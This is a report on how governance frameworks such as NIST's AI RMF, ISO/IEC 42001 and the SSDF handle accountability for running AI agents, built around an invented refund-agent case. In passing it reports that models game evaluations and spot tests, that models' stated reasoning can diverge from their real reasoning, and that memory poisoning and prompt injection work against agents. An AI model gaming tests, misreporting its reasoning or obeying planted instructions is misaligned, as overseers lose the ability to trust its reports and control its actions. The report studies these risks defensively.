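# Runtime accountability for autonomous AI agents in governance frameworks

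## AI agents, runtime and accountability: the basic ideas

An AI agent is a system, built around an AI model, that pursues a goal over several steps using tools that act on its surroundings. Agents send messages, move money and change code, often with nobody watching each step. Runtime is the time when a deployed agent is operating, as opposed to when people design, train, build or test it. Accountability means that an identifiable party must explain an action, with evidence, and must bear the consequences or repair the harm. Runtime accountability means that someone can trace any action of a running agent to that agent and to the party it acts for, check the action against the authority the agent had, stop it if necessary, and answer for it.

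Organisations already have many frameworks for managing the risks of AI, but these were mostly written with other systems in mind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors from companies, universities, governments and civil society, judges that most frameworks for general-purpose AI pay limited attention to the problems specific to agents. It is therefore an open question whether such frameworks still hold anyone to account once an agent is running.

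### How an agent works

An AI agent is built around a generative AI model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model alone cannot pay anyone or delete anything, so engineers surround it with software, known as scaffolding, that connects it to tools such as a mailbox, a database or a payment system. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent as at least one model plus scaffolding that equips it with tools for a range of discretionary actions. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the US agency that writes technical guidelines for industry and government.) Larger systems contain several sub-agents and more software to coordinate them.

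A model uses a tool by writing a request, known as a tool call, in a fixed format that gives the tool's name and details such as an order number and an amount. The scaffolding then carries out the request. This separation matters for accountability because other software or a person can check, delay or refuse the action before it happens.

The scaffolding also adds memory by saving notes from earlier work and giving them to the model later. Chu (2026) points out in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that filters on the input and output cover a plain language model, because it takes one input and returns one output. An agent carries information from one session to the next, so these filters no longer cover everything that shapes its behaviour.

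The parts work together in a loop. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from NIST, describes an agent that takes in instructions, fetches further information based on them, processes the results, may take an action, and returns a response. The agent may go back for more tools and information many times before it finishes. What it reads in the second round depends on what it found in the first, so nobody has written out the full sequence of steps in advance.

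NIST limits the subject to actions that change "external state", meaning lasting changes outside the agent itself. This covers a system that pays a customer's refund but not a chatbot that gives the customer wrong advice about refunds.

In an invented example, a retailer runs a customer-support agent that handles 4,000 refunds a day. The agent may refund up to €200 on its own. It passes each payment to another vendor's payment agent, which pays the customer. When a customer asks for a refund, the scaffolding gives the model the customer's message and the retailer's instructions. The model produces a tool call to look up the order, then another to find any notices about the product. If the refund looks due, it produces a third call, to the payment agent, and writes to the customer once the payment has gone through.

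One day the support agent mistakes a cancelled product recall for a live one. In 40 minutes it issues 312 refunds of €180, about one every eight seconds, for a total of €56,160. Each is within its €200 limit. Chu observes that attacks on agents can do harm through a combination of authorised actions, none of which is harmful by itself, and the retailer has the same problem here without an attacker.

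The retailer in this story is the deployer, the organisation that puts an agent to work in its own operations. It is also the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The customer is not the principal, even though the agent deals with customers. The deployer and principal can be different parties, as when a travel company (the deployer) runs an agent that books trips on behalf of a traveller (the principal). A provider is an organisation that develops a model or agent and supplies it to others. The retailer has at least two providers, one for each agent, and other companies may have trained the agents' underlying models.

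In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues divide the roles further, with separate tasks for model developers, agent developers, deployers and cloud platforms. They conclude that none of these parties can ensure alone that an agent is reliable and secure. This is sensible as engineering, but it also lets each party blame another.

### Why testing before release does not settle it

The retailer should have tested its agent properly, and a good test might well have included a cancelled recall. But the agent's goal is something like "resolve the customer's complaint", which leaves open what steps it will take. Booth and colleagues raise this problem in discussing least privilege, the security rule that a system should have only the permissions its task requires. They ask how anyone can apply the rule to an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

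Products, prices and recall notices also keep changing after the test, and staff connect the agent to new tools. Booth and colleagues raise the case of an agent that gains access to new sources and combines their data into an answer the user may have no right to see. A test of the old set-up could not have shown this.

An agent also changes as its memory fills up. The Singapore Consensus treats this as a separate risk because, after running for a while, an agent may no longer behave as it did when someone approved it. Bengio and colleagues cite work from Shanghai AI Lab on agents that improve themselves through experience, in which particular incidents in an agent's history could trigger a decline in its safety behaviour. Outsiders can also tamper with memory. Chu reports an experiment called MINJA in which attackers who could only send queries to an agent planted entries in its memory 98.2%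 of the time.

Interactions between agents make their behavior harder to predict. The retailer can thoroughly test its support agent, and the payment vendor its payment agent, without either learning how the payment agent responds to 312 plausible but mistaken requests in a row. Errors can spread and grow as they pass from one agent to another.

Test results are also weaker evidence than they look. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evaluation gap" in which AI systems often do well in controlled tests and worse in real conditions. They add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a good result may be partly due to the test setting. Participants in joint government testing of agents reached a similar view. On the website of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute,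 they call traditional evaluation methods insufficient for understanding how autonomous agents behave, and recall from earlier exercises that small changes in method can change the results a lot.

There may be no standard test for problems that develop slowly. Chu reviewed 116 papers on agent security and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. However, Chu classified the papers alone and the search ended in April 2026, so the review may have missed a benchmark, or one may have appeared since.

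The retailer can learn from testing how its agent is likely to behave. It also needs to know what the agent is doing during those 40 minutes and, afterwards, what it did.

### What accountability adds to safety, transparency and liability

Safety concerns whether harm happens, and accountability concerns what people can establish and demand when it does. A company can have one without the other. One retailer's agent might run for years without an expensive mistake even though nobody at the company could explain any given refund. Another retailer might have a worse agent, which pays out €56,160 in error, but better accountability, because a named manager then produces the records, explains the mistake and recovers the money.

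Transparency means that people can get information about a system. Accountability depends on transparency but also requires somebody with a duty to act on the information. Suppose the retailer has a perfect log of all 312 refunds, so everybody can see what happened. There is still no accountability if the support agent's provider blames the retailer's recall notices, the retailer blames the provider, and the payment vendor points out that its agent paid exactly what it was told to pay.

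Liability is a legal obligation to compensate for harm, which a court can enforce. It is one of many ways to make a party bear the consequences. The retailer can correct its accounts, change its procedures or drop a vendor without going to court. Liability can exist without much accountability, since some legal rules make a party pay whether or not it can explain what went wrong.

The accountable party has to be a person or an organisation, because an AI agent has no money of its own to return and no job to lose. An agent can explain its actions, but the accountable party needs to check that explanation against other evidence. The Singapore Consensus cites research by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, which found that a model's written reasoning does not always match the reasoning that produced its answer.

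### Five questions to ask of any action

"Is this agent accountable?" is too vague a question to check. Five narrower ones are easier to put to a framework, a piece of software or a contract:

1. Which agent acted, and for whom?
2. Was the action within the authority the agent had?
3. Who could approve it or stop it?
4. What record shows what happened?
5. Who must answer for it and put it right?

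The refund case shows that none of them is trivial. The payment agent moved the money, but the support agent made the decision. Whether the refunds were within its authority depends on what the retailer authorised. If that was "any refund up to €200", all 312 were. If it was "refunds up to €200 that we owe", the ones based on the cancelled recall were not, and a check on the amount alone would not detect them. Nobody had to approve any of the payments, and whether anyone could have stopped them depends on who was watching and which of the two agents they could switch off. Two different vendors may hold the records, and at least three parties could be responsible for putting things right.

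Technical work on agents deals mostly with the first four questions. Booth and colleagues ask how to identify an agent, how it can prove its authority to perform a specific action, how to tie its identity to a human who gives approval, and how to keep tamper-proof logs that lead back to a human authorisation. The ten principles in the Singapore Consensus address similar issues. Bengio and colleagues describe the aim of one principle as establishing "which agent did what, on whose behalf, and with what authorisation", which is almost exactly the wording of the first two questions.

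The fifth question gets much less attention, and none of the ten principles is mainly about compensation. The closest is interruptibility, the ability to pause, stop and reverse an agent's actions. Under this principle, whoever controls the environment where the agent runs is responsible for undoing the effects of the agent's actions when necessary. That would help the retailer if the payments were still reversible. Otherwise, contracts and law would mostly determine who absorbs the loss.

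### Frameworks, standards and laws

The documents that bear on these questions differ in how binding they are. An organisation can adopt all, part or none of a voluntary framework, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. A certifiable standard sets requirements specific enough for an outside auditor to check, so an organisation can be certified as meeting them. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. A law is mandatory for the parties it covers, and an authority or a court can impose consequences on those who break it.

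Governance frameworks can call for human control of AI agents with different legal force. In a case study for its voluntary framework on agents, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends running a kill switch on a separate system, where the agent cannot tamper with it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires that people be able to interrupt a system, but only if the Act classes it as high-risk. A deployer reading both could miss that the first is voluntary and the second may not apply to its system.

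The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., February 2026) found that most risk-management initiatives were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. A voluntary framework can also become binding on a supplier if a customer writes it into their contract.

Recent US documents also use a different term for AI, "Super Intelligence", or SI. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with this term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order covers the executive branch's correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents, and that it defines SI by reference to the US Code's definition of artificial intelligence.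 Existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now, according to *AI by any other name?*, Dickey's analysis for a privacy professionals' association.

This is confusing because "superintelligence" normally means a hypothetical system that exceeds human abilities, while in the federal usage the retailer's refund agent is Super Intelligence too. Federal agencies have not switched completely, and Giella found both terms on pages of the State Department and the Department of Energy. The two NIST documents on agents, from January and February 2026, predate the order and use "AI". California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

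## What risk-management frameworks ask of a running agent

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide for organisations that design, develop, use or evaluate AI. NIST released it on 26 January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT appeared and well before anyone used an agent to process thousands of refunds a day.

The *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of NIST's framework, divides risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Their 72 numbered subcategories each describe something that should be true of a well-run organisation, such as having some way to list its AI systems (Govern 1.6). NIST warns that the actions "do not constitute a checklist" and expects some organisations to pick the ones that suit them, so an organisation cannot fail the AI RMF in the way it can fail an audit.

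### The four functions of the AI RMF

Govern is about the organisation more than any single system. Under Govern 2.1, roles and lines of communication for managing risk "are documented and are clear to individuals and teams throughout the organization". Under Govern 2.3, executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. Govern 3.2 adds policies on who oversees AI systems and on "human-AI configurations", the ways people and AI systems share work. At the retailer, somebody would be responsible for the support agent and would know that they were.

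Govern 1.5 includes "ongoing monitoring" of the risk-management process, which the organisation should review at set intervals. An organisation could comply fully without examining anything its agent did. Govern 1.7 is more useful here because it covers retiring a system safely, and a retired agent can leave behind passwords and permissions that still work.

In the Map function, an organisation writes down what a system is for, and much of this happens before deployment. Map 3.3 covers the system's intended scope and Map 3.5 the processes for human oversight. The retailer would record that its agent resolves complaints and may refund up to €200. Under Map 2.2 it would also document the limits of what the system knows and how people will use and oversee its output. This fits a system that gives a credit score to a bank clerk, who then decides on the loan. It fits the refund agent less well,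 because the agent may have paid the refund before anyone looks at its output.

Measure has the clearest language about operation. Under Measure 2.4, the organisation monitors the behaviour of a system and its components "when in production". Measure 2.6 calls for regular safety evaluation and for evidence that the system can "fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". Under the same measure, safety metrics should reflect, among other things, real-time monitoring and response times to failures. Measure 3.3 gives users and affected communities a way to report problems and appeal against outcomes.

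Manage covers what to do about the risks. Manage 2.4, the closest the Core comes to an off switch, calls for mechanisms, and people assigned to use them, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use. Manage 4.1 covers monitoring plans after deployment, including "appeal and override, decommissioning, incident response, recovery, and change management". Manage 4.3 calls for the organisation to track incidents, recover from them and tell the people affected.

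The Core therefore covers running systems in several places, as well as design and testing. It leaves the practical details to the organisation, which decides how often to check the system, what to measure, how quickly the off switch must work and whether it stops one action or the whole system.

NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). According to an update to the web version, the White House told NIST in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. None of those changes concerns agents, though the new version could still address them. NIST has also begun work on a profile for critical infrastructure, publishing a concept note in April 2026.

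### Profiles for generative AI and cybersecurity

A profile adapts a general framework to one kind of system or setting. In July 2024, NIST published AI 600-1, a profile of the AI RMF for generative AI. It covers only risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, according to its scope statement, which is reproduced in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*. It suggests actions for these risks under the same four functions. The profile is relevant to the model inside the retailer's agent, and it is no more binding than the AI RMF.

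The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, IR 8596 (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), builds on NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework. It applies the framework's six functions (Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover) to securing AI systems, to using AI for defence and to withstanding attacks that use AI.

The draft drew more than 1,400 comments. After analysing them, NIST concluded that the profile needed further revision to deal with agents. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for an online working session on 5 May 2026, lists measures that the next draft might include, all much more specific than anything in the AI RMF. Each agent would have its own identity and share no credentials with other agents or services. Sensitive operations would need extra authorisation, and transactions would have limits. Logs would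 cover prompts, retrieved content, tool calls and approvals, and the organisation would link an agent's actions to the user or agent that requested them. The list also includes rate limits, the ability to undo actions, and kill switches.

These were examples for discussion, so some may never reach the final text. In November 2026, NIST's project page, which used the new name *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

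### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers an organisation's AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and regular reviews it uses to control its work with AI. Auditors can check the standard's requirements, so it is stricter than the AI RMF for any organisation that claims to conform to it.

It is less clear that the standard covers individual actions. In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) considers ISO/IEC 42001, four related international standards and the AI RMF as possible sources of runtime rules for agents. Koch finds that they establish who is responsible and how an organisation should handle risk, but do not define a language for writing rules that software can apply, a standard way of describing an action, or a model of how a system would carry out the rules. Koch concludes that an organisation can satisfy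 such a framework while its agent still runs without meaningful controls.

Koch worked from public descriptions of the ISO standards instead of reading them clause by clause, and acknowledges that this approach cannot prove that something is missing from them. The finding is therefore firmer for the AI RMF, which anyone can read and check, than for ISO/IEC 42001.

### The frameworks against the five questions

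In the table, "required" applies only to organisations that claim to conform to ISO/IEC 42001. The entries for that standard are based on its general character as a management-system standard and on Koch's reading of the public descriptions. The last column shows what NIST put up for discussion in May 2026, which is not yet guidance.

| Question | AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 | Proposed agent measures for the Cyber AI Profile |
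|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted, and for whom? | Suggested: a list of AI systems. Absent: a way to tie an action to an agent and its principal | Absent: a standard way to describe an action and who took it | Suggested: a unique identity for each agent, and records linking actions to whoever requested them |
| Was the action within the agent's authority? | Suggested: a documented scope. Absent: a check on each action | Absent: a language for rules that software can apply | Suggested: approved tools, minimum access, transaction limits |
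| Who could approve it or stop it? | Suggested: human oversight, and people assigned to deactivate the system. Absent: approval of single actions | Required: assigned responsibilities. Absent: a defined mechanism for approving or stopping an action | Suggested: approval for high-risk actions, rapid disabling of an agent, kill switches |
| What record shows what happened? | Suggested: monitoring and incident tracking. Absent: a log of each action | Required: documentation of the management system. Absent: a defined format for a record of each action | Suggested: tamper-resistant logs of prompts, tool calls and approvals |
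| Who must answer for it and put it right? | Suggested: named roles, executive responsibility, recovery. Absent: compensation | Required: assigned responsibilities within the organisation | Suggested: accountability for decisions, recovery plans. Absent: compensation |

The AI RMF answers the fifth question best, though only for responsibility inside the organisation, and the first question worst. This makes sense for a document from 2023. A bank with one credit-scoring model doesn't need to ask which system produced a score or on whose behalf. That question becomes difficult when an agent can pass work to another company's agent.

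### What a conforming retailer would have had in place

If the retailer had adopted all 72 subcategories and met ISO/IEC 42001, it would have listed its support agent before the mistake, with a written scope and a named manager. It would have assessed the risk of wrong refunds and decided how much risk it could tolerate. It would also have had a monitoring plan, a way to switch the agent off and a procedure for incidents.

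Whether any of this would have helped during the 40 minutes depends on how the retailer had set up its monitoring. If refunds normally arrive evenly around the clock, the agent pays about 28 every ten minutes. The mistake adds 78 to each ten-minute count, and a manager watching that count would almost certainly notice. A daily report would show 4,312 refunds instead of the usual 4,000, an increase of under 8% that a manager might mistake for a busy day.

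Both managers are monitoring the system in production, as Measure 2.4 suggests. The first might stop the agent after ten minutes, with 78 wrong refunds paid at a cost of €14,040. The second would lose the full €56,160. The reference to real-time monitoring in Measure 2.6 supports the ten-minute count, but the retailer would still have to choose the right thing to count, because the agent would appear to be performing very well if the retailer tracked the share of complaints resolved.

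The payment agent adds a difficulty because it belongs to a vendor. Manage 3.1 covers regular monitoring of risks from third parties. Govern 6.2 covers contingency plans for failures in third-party systems "deemed to be high-risk", and a retailer might not put a payment service that has always paid correctly in that category. The retailer's own off switch would stop new requests from the support agent but might not stop refunds already waiting in the vendor's system.

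Conforming to the framework would help more after the wrong refunds went out. The retailer would know who was in charge, and that person would have a procedure for recovering the money and telling the customers and the vendor. Finding the 312 wrong refunds among the day's correct ones could still be slow, since no subcategory specifically calls for a record of each tool call and the recall notice that prompted it.

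So it would have mattered, though mainly to the clean-up. A retailer could also follow every subcategory sensibly and still pay all 312 refunds.

### From a goal to a rule that software can apply

Koch proposes a way to close this gap. An organisation takes a goal from a framework and rewrites it as a control with seven parts:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

The symbol κ stands for the control as a whole. For the goal that the agent should pay only refunds the retailer owes, the parts could be as follows:

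- *a*, who is acting: the support agent
- *x*, the kind of action: issuing a refund because of a recall
- *r*, the resource or outside effect: the retailer's money
- *φ*, the condition: a recall now in force covers the product
- *δ*, the decision: allow the refund if the condition holds, and otherwise send it to a person
- *ε*, the evidence: a record of the recall's status at the moment of payment
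- *o*, the accountable owner: the retailer's head of refunds

Software applying this rule would have held back all 312 refunds if it had checked the recall's status itself. If it had relied on the agent's account, it would have repeated the mistake. The rule includes the last two parts because Koch considers a rule hard to audit if it has no owner or no attributable record.

Not every goal can become a rule of this kind. Koch's test is whether software can observe the relevant facts before the action, the rule is clear-cut, stopping to check is practical, and a later review would come too late. For a hypothetical agent that buys supplies for a company, a rule that a person must approve purchases above €5,000 passes easily, but a requirement to rank suppliers fairly does not, because fairness calls for judgement. Koch would handle fairness through the design of the ranking, periodic audits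 and human review of exceptions.

The method is a proposal that Koch has not tried on working agents, but it shows how much work remains after an organisation adopts a framework. The deployer still has to find the condition, decide what happens when it fails and connect the check to the right tool.

### The planned control overlays for agents

A NIST project could do some of this work for deployers. It builds on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. A control is a safeguard, such as restricting what a user may do or keeping audit records. Organisations normally start from a standard selection of controls, called a baseline, and adapt it to their systems.

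An overlay is a set of controls already adapted for one type of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes it as fully specified, with enhancements and extra guidance. An overlay for a single agent could set out how the existing least-privilege control applies to the agent's tools. An overlay for several agents would also have to cover one agent passing a request to another, as the retailer's support agent does with every refund.

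The project began in August 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). In October 2026, NIST renamed it Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) to follow the executive order on terminology.

NIST has made slow progress on agents. In early December 2026, the page for its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS)* still listed the single-agent and multi-agent overlays only as proposed use cases, alongside generative AI assistants, predictive AI and the developers of AI systems. Beyond the concept paper, NIST had published only an annotated outline for predictive AI, in January 2026. If the retailer also uses a model to predict fraud, it can consult that draft outline, but NIST has not yet published an equivalent for the agent that pays out the money.

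The overlays may also miss mistakes like the retailer's. NIST intends them to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, the usual aims of information security. The retailer's agent misread a notice and acted within the permissions it had been given. Nobody broke into the retailer's systems or stole data. Tighter permissions could have reduced the damage, but the retailer would need more than good security to work out whether it owed a customer €180.

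A second, broader NIST effort, the *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), began in February and has three parts: support for industry-led technical standards, support for open protocols that let agents work together, and research on security and agent identity. NIST's own guidelines under the initiative will be voluntary, and much of the result depends on what companies and standards bodies agree among themselves. NIST's request for information on agent security had received more than 500 responses by May 2026, and NIST (2026) planned to use them in its work on the agent overlay.

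### The dispute over technology neutrality

Critics make two complaints about the general frameworks. They say that the documents name goals without runtime mechanisms, and that they hardly mention agents.

The complaint about agents is right about the AI RMF, whose Core never uses the words "agent" or "permission". The draft Cyber AI Profile is more mixed. A cybersecurity professional quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025) objected that it had no guidance for systems in which one AI directs the work of another. Keyfactor read the same draft as treating agents seriously, with traceable identities, defined permissions and continuous logging, though it has an obvious interest in that reading because it sells digital-identity software. Both could be right, since a company could give each agent an identity and still not know how to manage a chain of them. NIST's conclusion that the draft needed revision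 is better evidence for the critics than either comment.

The complaint about mechanisms is mostly right, but the Core does call for monitoring in production, a means of deactivating a system, and people assigned to deactivate it. A retailer with nobody watching its agent and no way to stop it has ignored the AI RMF and cannot fairly blame the framework for being vague. The Core has nothing that applies to individual actions, such as a rule for checking a refund before payment.

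The defence is that this generality is deliberate. Megas and colleagues describe the Cyber AI Profile's recommendations as "technology-neutral", and Koch describes the ISO and NIST frameworks as technology-agnostic by design. A neutral framework can cover a fraud model, a chatbot and a refund agent without a new edition for each, and can also apply to systems its drafters never saw.

When NIST considered the comments on the profile, it had to decide how far to take this principle. It could add a separate section on agents, mention agents throughout, or add agent-specific material only to the outcomes where agents make a real difference. NIST preferred the last option because it thought a separate section would be hard to integrate and mentioning agents everywhere would overemphasize them. It also noted that readers had liked the existing structure.

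These are reasonable arguments about how to arrange a document, but they do not establish that a framework must stay general about mechanisms. NIST's preferred option would itself leave room for specific controls such as transaction limits and kill switches. A technology-neutral framework can also call for a cap on refunds per hour, because the cap would work in much the same way whether an agent, an ordinary program or a careless employee issued the refunds.

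A better argument for caution is that many mechanisms made specifically for agents are new and imperfect. Koch cites a system called ToolSafe, which checks each step an agent takes and reduced harmful tool calls under attack by 65% on average, so about a third still got through. A framework that made one such mechanism compulsory could commit organisations to something that a better method would soon replace. This risk is much smaller for simple measures like logs and spending limits, which organisations have used for decades.

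Neutrality also has drawbacks that its defenders tend to overlook. If every deployer must work out its own controls, large companies with security teams will manage, but many smaller ones will not. Auditors can also test little beyond whether the deployer followed its own plan, even if that plan was a daily report that could not catch a 40-minute mistake in time.

Some experts want a framework specifically for agents. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society which work on AI security mattered most. The participants ranked permission frameworks for agents' interactions third in importance. They ranked a risk-management framework for agents tenth in importance but fourth in cost-effectiveness.

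This is a small and selected group, and some of the study's co-authors stand to gain. One co-founded a company that makes tools for monitoring agents, and three work for a firm that sells security testing and audits. Gekker and colleagues disclose these conflicts and say that independent reviewers examined the paper with them in mind. The ranking is still a useful sign of what people in the field feel they lack, but it cannot show that a new framework would prevent losses.

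NIST seems to accept part of the criticism in practice, since it keeps its general frameworks neutral while writing separate documents about agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), released in October, is a voluntary guide for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and it may also apply to deployers. In November NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to reduce the damage, with comments due by 18 December. The retailer may find both useful, but its agent made the mistake in ordinary commercial use, and nobody had attacked it.

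## What secure-development frameworks cover and where they stop

A deployer can only use the limits, logs and off switches that its suppliers built into the software. Secure-development frameworks are guides for those suppliers. NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), also known as SP 800-218, first appeared in 2020 and reached version 1.1 in February 2022. It has four groups of practices:

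- Prepare the Organization: a software producer sets security requirements, assigns roles and secures the computers its programmers work on.
- Protect the Software: the producer limits who can change the code, and keeps a copy of each release with a record of where its components came from.
- Produce Well-Secured Software: the producer considers likely attacks during design, reviews and tests the code, and ships it with secure settings.
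- Respond to Vulnerabilities: the producer collects reports of security flaws after release, fixes them and looks for their causes.

Most secure-development work comes before release. The draft *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) explains that security problems generally cost less to address the earlier a producer deals with them. Programmers call addressing them earlier "shifting left". The SSDF describes results and leaves the choice of tools to the producer, so it can apply to a payroll program or an AI agent.

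The framework is also for organisations that acquire software, such as the retailer in the refund example, which depends on vendors for both agents. The retailer could write SSDF practices into its contracts. Where a vendor runs the software as a service, Booth and colleagues advise the customer to agree with the vendor on which of them is responsible for each task. Such an agreement would help the retailer if its vendors blamed each other.

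### Supplier attestations in US procurement

For a few years, the US government required companies that sold it software to sign a form declaring that they followed secure development practices based on the SSDF. The requirement followed an executive order that President Joe Biden signed in May 2021. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, told agencies to collect the forms.

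OMB withdrew the requirement in January 2026. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, told agency heads that each was "ultimately responsible" for the security of software on the agency's network. According to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026), OMB's reasons were that the old rules had diverted agencies from developing requirements to suit their own needs and had failed to account for insecure hardware. Agencies may still ask for the form, and may also ask for a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components. They must still keep complete inventories of their software and hardware, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026).

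An attestation helps with accountability because a customer can hold a particular company to its promise. But the promise covers only how the company built the software, so the support agent's provider could have signed the form truthfully and the agent could still have paid 312 wrong refunds. Under the new policy, more of the burden falls on the deployer, which usually knows less than the provider about how the agent works.

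### The AI profile and the draft of version 1.2

NIST adapted the SSDF to AI in July 2024 with a profile called *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), also known as SP 800-218A. The profile extends the framework's protections for code to training data and trained models. Under a new practice, producers check training data for tampering before using it and record its origin if known. Producers should also guard a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine its behaviour, and consider preventing all human access to them. They should test a model again after retraining it or adding new data sources.

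The profile suggests that producers consider checking that a model is not in a position to "make significant security decisions without a human in the loop". This comes close to the problem of agents, and an agent that could grant itself new permissions would be a clear case. The suggestion does not obviously cover a €180 refund, because that is a business decision.

The profile covers building a model into other software but not deploying or operating AI systems, and it addresses only cybersecurity risks. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that a producer can track each version of its source code but not everything that went into a model's weights. They advise producers to document whatever the practices do not cover.

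NIST published the draft of SSDF 1.2 on 17 December 2025, in response to an executive order issued that June. It adds two practices to the existing 19. One is that producers should continuously improve their security processes. The other is that they should test every release, roll it out in stages and provide a reliable way back to the previous version. The draft contains nothing specific to AI or agents, though staged updates would suit an agent well. A provider could try a new model on 40 of the retailer's 4,000 daily refunds before using it for the rest.

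Slides from NIST gave 31 March 2026 as the deadline for the final version of its revised *Secure Software Development Framework* (SSDF). On 13 April, the project page still listed version 1.1 as final, and it is unclear whether NIST has finished the revision since.

### Tasks that continue after release

Some SSDF tasks continue after release. Producers collect reports of possible vulnerabilities from customers, users and public databases, and keep testing the releases they support. They estimate how easily an attacker could exploit each flaw and how much damage this would do. Then they issue a fix or a temporary workaround, with advice on how to find the affected software. Afterwards they look for the root cause and for similar flaws elsewhere.

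The AI profile by Booth and colleagues goes further and recommends that producers log, monitor and analyse all of a model's inputs and outputs to detect security and performance problems. It also recommends setting criteria for when to stop using a model or return to an earlier version, and suggests being ready to continue the work by other means. For the retailer, this could mean having enough staff to handle refunds by hand.

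These recommendations are hard to reconcile with a scope that excludes operation. The logging recommendation also refers back to a task about monitoring development environments. A provider could reasonably conclude that monitoring the retailer's live refunds was someone else's job.

The response process suits ordinary software flaws because an engineer can reproduce them, trace them to a component and patch them. Suppose the refund tool does not check that an order belongs to the customer asking about it, so anyone who enters a stranger's order number can collect that stranger's refund. After a customer reports this, an engineer reproduces the flaw by entering someone else's order number. The engineer traces the problem to the order-lookup code, adds the missing check and ships an update. The provider then keeps a test for the flaw, as the SSDF suggests, so that nobody reintroduces it.

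### Why the mistaken refunds do not fit

In the retailer's case, no code is faulty. Each tool call is valid because it refers to a real order and the payment is below the €200 limit. The provider may not receive a report, because a customer who gets the refund they asked for has little reason to complain.

If the retailer does report the mistake, the provider will struggle to reproduce it. The provider's archive contains the software, but the agent's behaviour also depended on the recall notice as it stood that day, the retailer's instructions and perhaps the agent's memory. Even if the provider had all of these, the model might read the notice correctly on another attempt. If the agent misread one in 50 notices of this kind, an engineer who tested it on 20 of them would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no mistake.

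Assigning the mistake to a component is no easier. The model misread the notice, but the retailer may have worded the cancellation badly, and someone decided to let the agent act on its own reading. Even a complete and accurate software bill of materials might not help anyone find the cause.

The provider could reword the agent's instructions or retrain the model, but either change might affect how the agent handles other complaints. Restoring the previous model would help only if it read notices better. The most reliable repair is probably an independent check on the recall's status, as in the rule built with Koch's method. There is no faulty line of code to correct, so this check would be a new control, and it would not recover the €56,160.

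A software vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone get around a system's protections. The refunds are an example of harmful but permitted behaviour, in which the system does something its controls allow but its owner does not want. The tool calls alone may not show which has happened. If a fraudster had hidden text in the recall notice telling the agent to treat the recall as live, this would be a prompt injection, an attack in which an agent treats planted text as an instruction. The 312 payments could look the same, but the provider would have a vulnerability to fix.

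The SSDF's definition of a vulnerability may be broad enough to include the retailer's problem. Booth and colleagues count incorrect trust assumptions and outdated risk analysis as well as coding errors, and letting the agent pay based on its own reading was arguably an incorrect trust assumption. MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge*, a history of the US non-profit's catalogue of weaknesses, makes a related distinction between a vulnerability, which is a specific security problem, and a weakness, which is whatever allowed it to happen. A designer who thought in terms of weaknesses could have spotted the one in the retailer's system before the retailer lost any money.

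The SSDF's methods for finding such weaknesses focus mostly on attackers. They include threat modelling, attack modelling and mapping where an attacker could get in. A team using them would ask how a fraudster might obtain a refund, but might never ask what happens if the agent misreads a notice.

### A European standard that covers maintenance

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is a European standard that covers AI systems in use as well as in development. It builds on the British and American cybersecurity agencies' *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* and on a UK government code of practice, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

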